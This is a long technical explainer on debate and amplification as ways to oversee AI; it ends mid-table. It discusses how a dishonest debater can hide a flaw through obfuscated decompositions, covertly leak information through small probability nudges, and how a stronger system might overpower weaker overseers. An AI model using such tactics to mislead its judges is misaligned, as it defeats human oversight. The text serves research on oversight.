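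If human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations, a standard conjecture in computer science implies that each can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. All of the AI's reasoning could then be split into steps that a person can judge. But if the slowdown were a hundredth power, ten steps of the AI's reasoning would become $10^{100}$ steps for the human.

The model therefore has a second oracle, $D$, which represents what the debaters know. Both oracles can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". $D$ can settle every question that $H$ can, and possibly many more. Each of $D$'s answers also has a longer derivation that relies only on $H$. With these assumptions, one can write a recursive debate as a procedure. For example, Alice's argument might have 1,000 steps, each relying on an answer from $D$ whose derivation takes 1,000 human-checkable steps.

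1. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, including $D$'s answers.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-checkable steps behind it.
4. Bob points to one of those.
5. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to $H$.

Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of the million in the full human-checkable argument. One can add intermediate oracles, each able to answer slightly harder questions than the one below it. With five such layers, Alice writes 5,000 steps instead of $10^{15}$.

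The procedure fails even with two layers. Suppose that $D$ would answer "I don't know" to all 1,000 of the questions in Alice's argument. She can still write "yes" or "no" next to each, in such a way that exactly one answer is wrong. Bob has the same $D$, which doesn't help him find the error. To be sure of finding it, he has to work through all 1,000 derivations, which takes a million steps, the amount of work the recursion was meant to avoid. The claims about prime factors in different intervals are an example.

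In this model, 999 of Alice's 1,000 answers are correct, but she is dishonest about all of them because she claims to know answers that $D$ doesn't have. The judge can't detect this, since $H$ doesn't know the answers either.

### Decompositions that a debater can answer

An honest debater should be able to answer every subquestion that it raises. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this requirement formally, using a recursive decomposition of depth $d$ and width $q$. The main question has $q$ subquestions, each of those has $q$ more, and so on for $d$ levels. A fixed rule computes each answer from the $q$ answers below it. Humans judge the leaves, which are questions about small pieces of an underlying proof. For example, a computation with $2^{20}$ steps is correct if both halves are correct, and each half can be split in the same way. Repeated halving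 gives a decomposition of width 2 and depth 20 whose leaves are single steps.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of strategies available to a debater, such as all neural networks of a certain design and size. The decomposition is $\mathcal{A}$-provable with probability $1-\gamma$ if a single strategy in $\mathcal{A}$ meets all of these conditions on at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the questions that come up in training:

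- It gives the right answer to the main question.
- It gives the right answer to every subquestion at every level.
- It correctly reports every piece of the underlying proof that a leaf refers to.

To decide whether a large number is composite, a debater can run the Miller–Rabin test and split the calculation into halves, quarters and so on. Anyone who can redo the arithmetic can answer every subquestion, so this decomposition is $\mathcal{A}$-provable for any reasonable $\mathcal{A}$. Splitting the possible factors into intervals is also a valid decomposition, because correct answers to the subquestions give the correct conclusion. But it is $\mathcal{A}$-provable only if some strategy in $\mathcal{A}$ can factor large numbers.

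The same question can thus have one decomposition that a debater can answer and another that nobody can. A dishonest debater obfuscates by choosing the second. A protocol can require an honest debater to have an $\mathcal{A}$-provable decomposition, but requiring this of a dishonest debater doesn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore want a protocol that doesn't depend on knowing how hard the subquestions are. The honest debater should win without writing out the whole tree if the subquestions are easy, and the dishonest debater shouldn't benefit from choosing hard ones.

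The definition requires one strategy that works on most questions because otherwise it would be too easy to meet. For RSA-2048 alone, some network has the two prime factors stored in its weights and answers every question about intervals correctly, even though nobody knows how to find that network. No feasible network could store the factors of all the 617-digit numbers that might come up. The definition still requires only that a suitable strategy exist in $\mathcal{A}$, and training may not find it.

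The condition is also demanding, because the strategy has to be right about every subquestion, and many useful questions have no answer that a model could be sure of. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that current theorems guarantee nothing about the debate's output in such cases. The list proposes looking for a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate would at least return the model's real best guess. Its first suggestion is roughly that a model would count as honest if no simple procedure that can consult the model's abilities did much better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The model's mistakes would then be ones it had no way of noticing.

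### What the missing flaw costs in training

A debate in which Bob guesses can still end at the flaw, so one might hope that training would work with enough debates. Suppose that Alice splits her claim into $q$ subclaims in each of $d$ rounds, and that exactly one subclaim is false each time. If Bob can't tell which, he picks the false one with probability $1/q$ in each round. His chance of doing so in every round is

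$$\frac{1}{q} \times \frac{1}{q} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{q} = \frac{1}{q^d}.$$

An event with probability $p$ happens once every $1/p$ attempts on average, so it takes about $q^d$ debates to get one in which the judge sees a mistake. In the others, the dishonest Alice gets the same reward as an honest one would.

With five subclaims per round and eight rounds, Bob needs $q^d = 390{,}625$ debates on average to find the flaw once. If the judge needs one minute to decide each debate, that is about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, for one useful training signal. Even after that many debates, there is a 37% chance that Bob hasn't found the flaw. The tree also has 390,625 leaves, so the judge could read all of them in the same time at one minute each. With ten subclaims and ten rounds, the average is ten billion debates.

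These figures assume a judge who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong. In a million debates, an honest Alice would then lose about 10,000 because of the judge's mistakes, and a dishonest Alice would lose about 10,002 or 10,003. Each total varies by chance by around 100, so it would take more than a billion debates to detect that Alice loses more often when she is dishonest. A training algorithm would have to rely on the same tiny difference.

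The problem is how quickly $q^d$ grows with the number of rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol replaces $q$ in the formula with a measure of how fragile the argument is. This measure can be much smaller than $q$ if no single subclaim matters much.

### Why the method has to work for any judge

In the early 1990s, complexity theorists proved that a single untrusted prover, with no second debater, can convince a fast checker of any true statement in PSPACE. Their method makes a hidden flaw easy to find by turning logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes $xy$, and "x or y" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These formulas give the usual results for 0 and 1, but they also work for other numbers. For $x=3$ and $y=5$, the second gives $1-(-2)(-4) = -7$, which has no meaning in logic.

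The checker makes the prover commit to a formula that summarises a large part of the problem, then tests it at a random point. Two different formulas of low degree agree at very few points. For example, if their degree is 100 and the numbers come from a system with a billion elements, the formulas agree on at most one value in ten million. So a prover who lies about the summary has to defend a formula that is wrong almost everywhere, and a single random test will almost certainly expose the lie. In an obfuscated argument, the error sits in one leaf out of a million or more. This kind of encoding would spread the error over nearly the whole argument, so an opponent with no idea where to look would still find it.

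The method needs a formula for every step, including the judge's decisions, and no such formula exists for human judgement. A person can say whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, but cannot be asked for a verdict at $x = 3$. Human judgement therefore has to stay a black box that answers actual questions.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved gets access to the same black box, whatever the black box answers. The result about a single prover doesn't relativise. If the black box gives random answers, then with probability one there are problems solvable with polynomial memory and the black box for which a single prover can't convince the checker. The PSPACE result for debate relativises because its proof doesn't depend on how the black box works. The debaters take turns making choices, and the judge evaluates what is left at the end,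 querying the black box when necessary.

The same contrast appears at NEXP. The classical result uses two provers who can't talk to each other, and it depends on the algebraic trick. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP without that trick. This is a good reason to use debate for questions that depend on human judgement, even though a single prover would be enough if a program could judge every step.

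The requirement also rules out fixing obfuscated arguments by re-encoding them so that any error shows up everywhere. Such a fix would have to re-encode the judge's reasoning too, and a person's judgement has no formula. A neural network trained to imitate human judgements does have one and could replace the person, but a prover could then show only that the network gave a certain verdict, not that a person would have agreed with it. The prover would also have to carry out the whole human-checkable argument to encode it, and the original difficulty was that this argument may be too long.

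Requiring results to relativise is a rule of thumb, and someone may find a useful method that doesn't relativise. Recursive debate does relativise but still fails against obfuscated arguments, because the black box for human judgement doesn't model the limits of what the debaters know. A protocol also has to work when $D$ answers "I don't know".

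## Obfuscated decompositions in iterated amplification

Barnes and Christiano believed that the problem also limits iterated amplification, although that method has no opponent trying to win and the model only learns to imitate a person helped by copies of it. When a reader asked how, Barnes replied in the comments that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. She added that a tree with a bad split and a wrong answer can look just like one with a good split and a right answer, and that sometimes the only way to tell them apart is to unpack the whole tree.

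### One round of training

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a small firm made money last year. The firm made about $100,000 in every month except March, when a legal settlement left it with a loss of $1.4 million. Over the year it lost $300,000. A training round might go like this:

1. A person splits the question into twelve, one about each month's profit.
2. Each copy of the model gets one month. The records for a month run to 4,000 payments, more than a copy can add up in one step, so each copy gives the usual figure for such a firm, $100,000.
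3. The person adds up the figures and answers that the firm made $1.2 million. The addition is correct, and so are eleven of the twelve figures.
4. The model trains to give this answer directly.
5. In the next round, the bank asks about 20 firms, and the person asks one copy about each. The copy asked about this firm reports a profit of $1.2 million, and the twelve months no longer appear anywhere.

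The person could have split the question differently. If the owners put no money in and took none out, the year's profit is the change in the firm's net worth. Two copies that can read a balance sheet would report $5 million at the start of the year and $4.7 million at the end. Both splits are valid, but the model can answer only one set of subquestions, as with the two ways of showing that a number is composite.

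Imitation can teach the copies to guess even if they have no motive to. The training examples may all be correct monthly profits that people worked out with enough help in an earlier round. A model that can't add up thousands of payments in one step can't reproduce those answers, and it makes the fewest mistakes by giving the usual figure. If every example contains a figure, the training also doesn't teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

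Suppose that one month in 100 contains a large loss, that these losses occur independently, and that the copies miss all of them. The mistakes then add up quickly:

| Question | Months covered | Chance of at least one missed loss |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, one month | 1 | 1% |
| One firm, one year | 12 | 11% |
| 20 firms, one year | 240 | 91% |

Each copy could report its confidence, but a model that misses the large losses and one that reads every month correctly might both report 99%. The person, like the judge of a long debate, then couldn't tell a flawed answer from a correct one.

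Checking a few months doesn't help much either. A check of one random month from the firm's year has a 1 in 12 chance of picking March, and a full check of all 20 firms requires going through 960,000 payments. The person could try both splits and notice that one shows a profit and the other a loss. They would then know there is a mistake but not which tree contains it, and they would have to think of a second split that the model can answer.

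### What changes without an opponent

In a debate, the debater who hopes to win with an argument decides how to split it up. In amplification, a person or copies of the model that have learned to split questions as people do make that decision. The person doesn't know exactly what the model can answer and may ask for monthly profits in good faith, but a dishonest debater can look for subclaims that it is unsure about.

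In the basic version of amplification, nobody gains from splitting a question badly, so unanswerable questions would probably come up only by accident, and less often than a trained debater would produce them. Barnes made a similar comparison in a discussion with Filan about arguments that are wrong but very persuasive. She said that if that problem exists, debate will have it, while amplification might avoid it by luck. Amplification could lose this advantage if developers let the model propose the splits and reward it when people like the final answer, because splits that hide mistakes would then earn reward.

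Accidents are also harder to notice in amplification. In a debate over a false conclusion, the honest debater says that the conclusion is wrong, even if it can't say why. In amplification, it's possible that nobody suspects a problem. The final answer also uses every part of the tree, so the guess about March affects it every time, while a debate follows only one path.

There is less evidence of obfuscation in amplification than in debate, and the OpenAI team's case against amplification is theoretical. Barnes told Filan that a human test of a tree with 30 nodes would need 30 people, since each person should see only their own question. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge, which made debate much easier to study.

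### How large a tree can be

Barnes said she planned to publish a fuller post on amplification soon, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. A later reader couldn't find it among her posts and asked whether it was still a draft. Her *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* doesn't include the promised argument.

The closest thing to a follow-up is Christiano's November 2021 reply to a newcomer's question, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* He still considered amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems. But he said that the size of a usable tree now seemed to be "bounded by the capability of your models", although it could still be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer can handle. This is the counterpart of the MA limit on debate. The person at the bank never has to look at the 960,000 payments if the model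 has enough computing power to go through them. If it doesn't, another layer of subquestions only adds more guesses that the person doesn't see.

Christiano had written about some of these limits before 2018, but it was unclear whether they called for a different algorithm or just some adjustments. These limits eventually led him to imitative generalisation, which he saw as closely related to iterated amplification, with basically the same upper limit of what a large tree of people could work out.

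### Whether people can find good splits

Researchers call this general approach factored cognition, which means breaking hard thinking into small, mostly independent tasks. Its idealised form is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Barnes and Christiano's factored cognition hypothesis is roughly that a large HCH tree could work out a substantial part of what a model knows.

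Unanswerable subquestions don't refute this hypothesis. In the bank example, HCH would assign more people to March until they had added up every payment. The problem arises when a model that answers in one step replaces those people.

Some critics doubt the hypothesis itself, because people usually solve a hard problem by asking a question, learning from the answer, and asking a better question, rather than by splitting the problem up once and solving the parts. Someone who spends years on a problem can do this thousands of times, while a person in the tree may have only an hour. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by 10%. Ten answers multiply it by 2.6, and a hundred by almost 14,000. The person could ask the copies which question to ask next, but finding the right question may be as hard as solving the problem.

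If the critics are right, people will often choose bad splits because they don't yet understand the problem. Debate has an advantage here because an honest debater already has an answer and can choose the split that explains it best, although a dishonest debater can deliberately choose a bad one. Defenders of factored cognition reply that small human trials are a poor guide to what large trees can do, since software could help split problems and could reuse strategies that worked before.

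Another criticism is that the people in the tree can only exchange text. A copy working on March might notice a lawsuit that matters a great deal to the bank. But if the question was only about March's profit, the copy may answer with just a number and leave out the lawsuit.

### Errors between the parts

Software agents that divide up their own work already run into this. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives two examples in which each step seems sensible by itself. In one, an agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions notices that most use of one tool comes from service accounts, which belong to programs, but passes on only the logins by people, so a heavily used tool looks idle. In the other, the agent converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes the contracts easier to compare but hides that one annual contract renews next week.

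*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares five ways of dividing a tax question among language-model workers. With the widest scope, 30 of 49 wrong answers first went wrong when the system worked out which jurisdiction applied. With the narrowest tasks, only 6 of 46 wrong answers first went wrong there, but 39 first went wrong at the last step, where a worker had to combine the results. Two settings in between did best, with 34 wrong answers each. This was a pilot in one narrow field, so the best number of pieces may well differ elsewhere.

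One remedy is to check the whole as well as the parts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a model that checks a complete solution for errors, then splits it in two and checks each half, and keeps splitting until the pieces are small enough. The model sees the full solution at every stage and collects the possible errors from all the pieces, so it has a chance to catch the contract that renews next week. But it has to check every piece, and it will miss any mistake it can't recognise at any scale.

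Checking a step also requires something independent to check it against. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) gives a mathematician's account of working with an AI system that replaced problems with easier ones. A subtly wrong replacement "looks exactly like one that is right", and if nobody tested the step against something known independently, the contradiction turned up much later and far from its cause.

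Splitting a task works much better when the model can do every step. In an early test, EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, GPT-3 solved 66% of arithmetic problems with one level of nesting when it worked in steps, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures fell to 17% and under 2%, because a single wrong step spoils the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) addresses this with a system that gives each step to a separate model call, corrects errors as it goes, and discards outputs that look unreliable.

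This requires the model to get each step right at least some of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this as a condition of its guarantee and warns that planning without intermediate checks may not divide into such steps. The monthly profits don't meet the condition, because a copy asked about March a hundred times would give the usual figure every time, and a majority vote would confirm it.

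*Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating several models, therefore doesn't split a problem into parts that it can't check individually. Instead, it solves the problem in one piece and checks the result. This avoids some bad splits, but it also rules out splitting tasks whose parts have no reliable test, which are the tasks where people would most need amplification.

Splitting a task can also make failures easier to see. *SheetMind* (2025) tested a spreadsheet-editing system on 221 tasks. Adding a manager that divided up the work reduced the share of plausible but wrong files by 8.1 percentage points, mostly because more failures became visible, such as subtasks that never finished. This helps when a worker gets stuck, but not when it returns a confident guess, as the copy did for March. A reviewer shown only one subtask also marked correct intermediate steps as failures because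 later steps were still undone.

### Judging results instead of reasons

Christiano described recursive reward modelling as another way around the limits of amplification. Weaker AI systems help people judge the results of a stronger system's actions after the fact, so the stronger system can use abilities that nobody could explain in advance. For example, a model trained on loan repayment records might learn to recognise a firm in trouble from patterns it can't describe. The bank can judge the model by which loans are repaid, without having to break those patterns into questions.

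The bank learns this only after it has lent the money, which is tolerable for one loan but not for an action that nobody can undo. Christiano worried that a group of weaker systems would have to keep a stronger one in check, with catastrophic consequences if they failed. He expected developers to evaluate plans in advance as well and reject the predictably dangerous ones. The remaining danger would be a plan that looked harmless beforehand but let the stronger system overpower the slightly weaker ones. If the results are too complicated for a person to judge, evaluating them requires another tree of subquestions, some of which may also be unanswerable.

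Christiano thought it quite plausible that recursive reward modelling would break down only long after AI had fundamentally changed the world. He wasn't comfortable relying on that in his own research, but he called this a choice of method and said most people cared more about whether an algorithm works in practice.

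## Writing the whole argument out in doubly-efficient debate

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 post suggested a remedy. Each debater would first write a detailed argument in language the judge can follow, and then read the other's. During the debate, both could quote short passages from their opponent's text. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If it quoted a statement as unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to reply with the sentences that support it.

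Barnes replied that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down, which is the limit to MA again.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later proved what this kind of protocol can do, in a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They call it doubly-efficient debate because the judge and the honest debater both need only a feasible amount of work.

### One bad step

The protocol assumes a procedure that would settle the question if someone followed it to the end. Some steps may require a person's judgement. Alice says that the procedure gives the answer yes, and Bob disputes this. In the simplest version, people's judgements are fixed, so asking the same question twice gives the same answer. The debate then goes like this:

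1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure, ending with the answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it relies on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries, and asks a person if the step calls for human judgement. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice does.

The firm in the amplification example lost $300,000 over a year with 48,000 payments. Alice claims that it made $1.2 million. She can no longer give only twelve monthly figures, because the procedure is to add up the payments, and she has to write the running total after each one. Bob adds them up too and looks for the first line where her total differs from his. Her total on the line before was right, so the mistake must be on this line. The judge checks whether the previous total and the payment in the firm's records give the new total.

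The proof is essentially that a record ending in the wrong answer must have a first entry that differs from the correct record, and that entry can't follow from the ones before it. If Alice is honest, every entry is correct, so Bob loses whichever one he names.

The judge can skip the rest of the record because the rules allow cross-examination, which for Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript. They also give a version without cross-examination, in which Alice states where the procedure stood halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. With 48,000 payments, that takes 16 rounds. The judge has to read every state Alice gives, which is easy for a running total but laborious if each state is the full memory of a large program.

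The halving version is recursive, but obfuscated arguments don't defeat it, because Bob can run both halves himself and see which one goes wrong. The disputed stretch halves each time, so in total he does about as much work as running the whole procedure twice. Recursion fails when the debaters argue about a computation too long for either of them to carry out.

Bob does the searching, so the protocol needs a capable opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for the same kind of computation, but a single prover can't always convince the judge if human judgement is a complete black box.

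### How few bits the judge has to read

The February 2026 paper in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits a judge must read builds on the same idea.

They first compare two ways of debating the output of a circuit. In one, the debaters walk down from the output, one gate at a time, and the judge reads the path they took. In the other, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names a wrong one. For a circuit with a million gates arranged 1,000 deep, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits with the first method and the 23 counted earlier with the second. Writing out every value is much more work for Alice, but it saves the judge time and makes the flaw easier to find.

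The paper then applies the second method to the judge. Working out who won a long debate is itself a computation, so Alice writes it out, Bob names a step, and the judge checks only that step. The logarithmic bound therefore holds for any debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide. For an input of a million bits, the bound is roughly 20 bits. Conversely, debate can already efficiently decide any problem that a judge can decide by reading so few bits.

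For many problems, the number of bits the judge reads can't be reduced much further. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, can read fewer than $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ different positions across all possible choices. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge could never read some of them, so at least 20 bits are needed. Letting the judge flip coins and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

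The debaters in this paper are "all-powerful", and one of its open problems is whether the result holds when their computing power is limited. The assumption is harmless for a circuit of a million gates, since Alice and Bob only have to evaluate the circuit. It matters for the hardest problems in PSPACE, where just playing the original debate well may be infeasible. If the honest debater can't find the flaw, it doesn't help that the judge needs only 20 bits to confirm it.

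The paper's judge is a program, and the number of bits it reads doesn't measure how much human judgement it needs. How many questions it would have to ask people is another open problem. An expert might take an afternoon to check a single entry in a transcript.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about questions such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each answer as the result of picking a person at random and asking them. There is then no single correct record for Alice to write, so she has to get the probabilities right instead. In the caffeine review, for instance, each step goes as follows:

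1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, given the record so far. She might say that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the record says yes. Otherwise it says no.
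4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute the probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks a sample of raters the question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her 75%, and Bob wins if it isn't. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record determines the winner.

If Alice could draw the shared random number herself, she could state accurate probabilities throughout and then pick whichever outcomes suited her. Adding two numbers this way prevents that, because the result is random as long as one of them is. For example, if Alice's copy always answers 0.9 and Bob's copy answers 0.35, the sum is 1.25 and the result is 0.25, which Alice could not have arranged.

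The judge's sample gives only an estimate, so the test has to tolerate small errors. Alice could therefore shade every probability slightly in her favour, and over a million steps the shading could add up to a false conclusion. The theorem rules this out by requiring the procedure to be $K$-Lipschitz:

$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}=1]\right| < K \cdot \max_z \left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

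Here $M$ is the procedure, $O$ gives people's actual judgements, $O'$ is any other set of judgements, and $z$ ranges over the questions. If no individual probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by less than $K$ points.

Suppose the procedure surveys 1,000 people to find what share support a policy. Shifting everyone's probability of saying yes by one percentage point shifts the result by one percentage point, so $K$ is about 1. If the procedure instead asks whether the number of supporters is odd, one wrong answer flips the result. With a 1% chance of error in each answer, the result is no better than a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such a question almost meaningless for noisy data.

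A long conjunctive argument is also fragile. If its conclusion needs a yes on each of 1,000 judgements, the conclusion is certain when every rater would say yes to each one, but its probability falls to 37% when only 99.9% would. For even smaller changes, the conclusion's probability changes nearly 1,000 times as much as each judgement's, so $K$ is at least 1,000. The judge's sample grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves human effort only when $K$ is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a long conjunctive argument that rests on uncertain judgements, $K$ is far above that limit.

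The sample is large even for robust procedures. With the constants in the proof, a procedure with $K = 1$ has a tolerance of one part in 600, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. This still counts as a constant number of judgements in theory because it doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could surely manage with far fewer answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants, and recommend trusting the Lean constants if in doubt.

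Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can nudge her probabilities within the tolerance to pass on information about some other question, and still win. Each nudge reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also look for a persistent bias across several rounds, which means more work for the judge. This is a different problem from obfuscation, because the debate still reaches the right answer.

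### The work for each party

The following table shows what the theorems require if the procedure has $T$ steps and a question to a person has length $l$. The amounts of work leave out constant factors.

| | Fixed judgements | Varying judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | $T \log T$ | $K^2\, T \log T$ |
| Judge's work | $l \log T$ | $K^2 + l \log T$ |
| Questions to people | a fixed number | $K^2$ |
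| Honest debater wins | always | at least 60% of the time |

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. When judgements are fixed, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem without a debate. This is the main improvement on the 2018 theorem, where the honest debater might need exponentially many steps. A 60% chance of winning is enough for training because honesty still earns more reward on average. To get a reliable verdict on a single question, one can run 101 debates and take the majority, which is right about 98% of the time.

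When judgements vary, the debaters also have to estimate the probability at each step. Bob stops the debate only if Alice's figure clearly differs from his own estimate, because he loses if the raters agree with her. Both debaters use larger samples than the judge, since a mistake at any of the $T$ steps could make them lose the debate, while the judge tests only one step. But they sample from their own predictions of what people would say, so nobody has to question more raters.

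Alice can supply the procedure instead of the person asking. She first proposes a solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review with a justification of each part, and the debate is then about whether the solution passes a careful check. In this case, the theorem assumes that the honest debater starts with a correct solution, and it doesn't cover the work of finding one.

### Why nobody can obfuscate, and the price

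An obfuscated argument relies on claims that nobody has done the work to support, such as "There is no prime factor in this interval." In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the division for every candidate in the interval. For RSA-2048 this would take about $2^{1024}$ lines, so she can't present the argument. For a small number she can, but Bob can repeat the divisions and find the false one. An honest debater who says that RSA-2048 is composite only needs to write out a primality test, which is short. Any flaw must therefore be in text that Bob can check with about as much effort as Alice spent writing it.

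This holds only if the debaters can predict people's judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong. If neither debater knows how raters would answer, Alice can state confident guesses and the obfuscation problem returns. In their ICML talk slides, they also list questions that human judges systematically get wrong as future work. A debater could build a case on such a question, and checking the step with people would confirm the mistake.

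Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out much more of her argument. In the code review example, she only had to trace one function on one input. Under doubly-efficient debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe in their later paper, she has to document how and why every piece of the code works, completely enough to answer any plausible criticism before Bob raises it. She would have to trace every function, explain what every library does and say which version is running in production. With 500 functions, 20 kinds of input for each and 100 steps per trace, the traces alone would take a million steps instead of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement "a significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate.

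Alice would also have to write out the whole argument after training. In doubly-efficient debate, the two models still debate when the system is in use, but without human judges, and the user trusts Alice's answer if Bob finds no flaw. Each new change to the code would need its own documentation.

For some tasks, the human-checkable record would be too long for anyone to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask whether a protocol could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring such a record. Their next attempt, prover-estimator debate, uses recursion again and changes who has to find the mistake.

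## Shifting the burden of proof with prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate makes Alice write out her whole argument so that Bob can find the mistake in it. Prover-estimator debate goes back to short, branching arguments and doesn't require Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and correctly say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, she can't do this reliably, and on average she gains nothing from the argument.

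Bob is in roughly the position of Frances Kelsey, who could hold up the approval of thalidomide without knowing what was wrong with it. But if Bob gives a low probability to a subclaim that Alice knows is true, she can take that subclaim to the judge and win.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't easily say where they are, and the author probably can't either. Recursive debate still requires the reviewer to point to a specific part. In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the reviewer, can instead rate the parts of the code as doubtful. To get any reward, Alice, the author, has to submit code that is easier to vouch for, for example with enough tests that it probably works even if Bob doesn't fully trust any one of them.

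### The rules

The current rules date from July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of their 2025 paper. A debate has $d$ rounds, and in each round Alice splits a claim into $q$ subclaims. The number $\rho$ limits how much errors can grow on the way up the argument tree: if no subclaim's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the claim they support is off by at most $\rho$ points. The debate goes like this:

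1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If the result matches Alice's answer, she gets a reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
4. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims.
5. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
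6. A random draw picks one of these combinations according to Bob's probabilities. A rule fixed in advance determines whether the current claim would be true in that case, and Alice gains or loses depending on what she said in step 3.
7. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob's distribution implies for it, and the debate returns to step 3.
8. After $d$ rounds, Alice says one last time whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and the judge decides whether the claim is true.

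Neither debater controls the random draws. Number the rounds downwards from $d$ to 1. Alice's reward in round $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{k}}\; a\,(z - p).$$

Here $p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true in the draw and 0 otherwise. The number $a$ is $+1$ if Alice said "too low", $-1$ if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The same formula applies to the judge's decision, with $k = 0$ and the judge's verdict as $z$. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ at every step, from $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for the opening answers to 1 for the judge's decision.

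The judge settles only one small claim per debate, and the other rewards depend on whether Bob's numbers agree with each other. If the last claim is about part of a longer proof, Alice has to state that part without seeing the rest of the debate, much as in cross-examination, so she can't adapt it to the attack.

### Four modules and one fault

Suppose a program has four modules. Both debaters know from a crash report that exactly one module is faulty, but neither can tell which, and the judge can't interpret the report. Alice claims that the program is correct and splits this into four claims, one for each module, that the module is sound. Under recursive debate, Bob would have to choose one module to dispute, and three times out of four he would choose a sound one and lose.

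Now he can say that exactly one module is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each module then has a 75% chance of being sound. Suppose the judge can check a module directly, and that Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. If the module is sound, she gains 0.25. If it is the faulty one, she loses 0.75. On average she gets

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.25 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.75 = 0.$$

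Saying "too high" reverses both signs, which also gives zero, and the choice of module makes no difference. She could do better only if she knew something about where the fault is.

Bob has to give a joint probability distribution over the modules, not just a probability for each. If the rules treated his four figures of 75% as independent, they would imply a $0.75^4 \approx 32\%$ chance that the whole program is correct, although he had said at the start that it certainly wasn't. Alice could exploit this by saying that his first estimate was too low. Here $\rho$ is 4, because the program works only if all four modules do, and four separate 1% chances of a fault can add up to 4%. With one round, the stakes for the split are $1/4$, so she would gain about 0.08 on average. An honest answer would gain her only $1/16$, or about 0.06, so she would do better by lying. With a joint distribution,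 Bob can say that exactly one module is faulty, which leaves no inconsistency to exploit.

The same approach works over several rounds. Suppose each module has four functions, exactly one of the 16 functions is faulty, and the judge can check only one function. After Alice picks a module, Bob says there is a 75% chance that all its functions are sound, and a 6.25% chance for each function that it is the faulty one. The table shows what happens if Alice says "too low" every time.

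| Step | Bob's earlier probability | What it is compared with | Stakes | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | Program correct: 0% | Alice's answer, "correct" | 1/64 | 0 |
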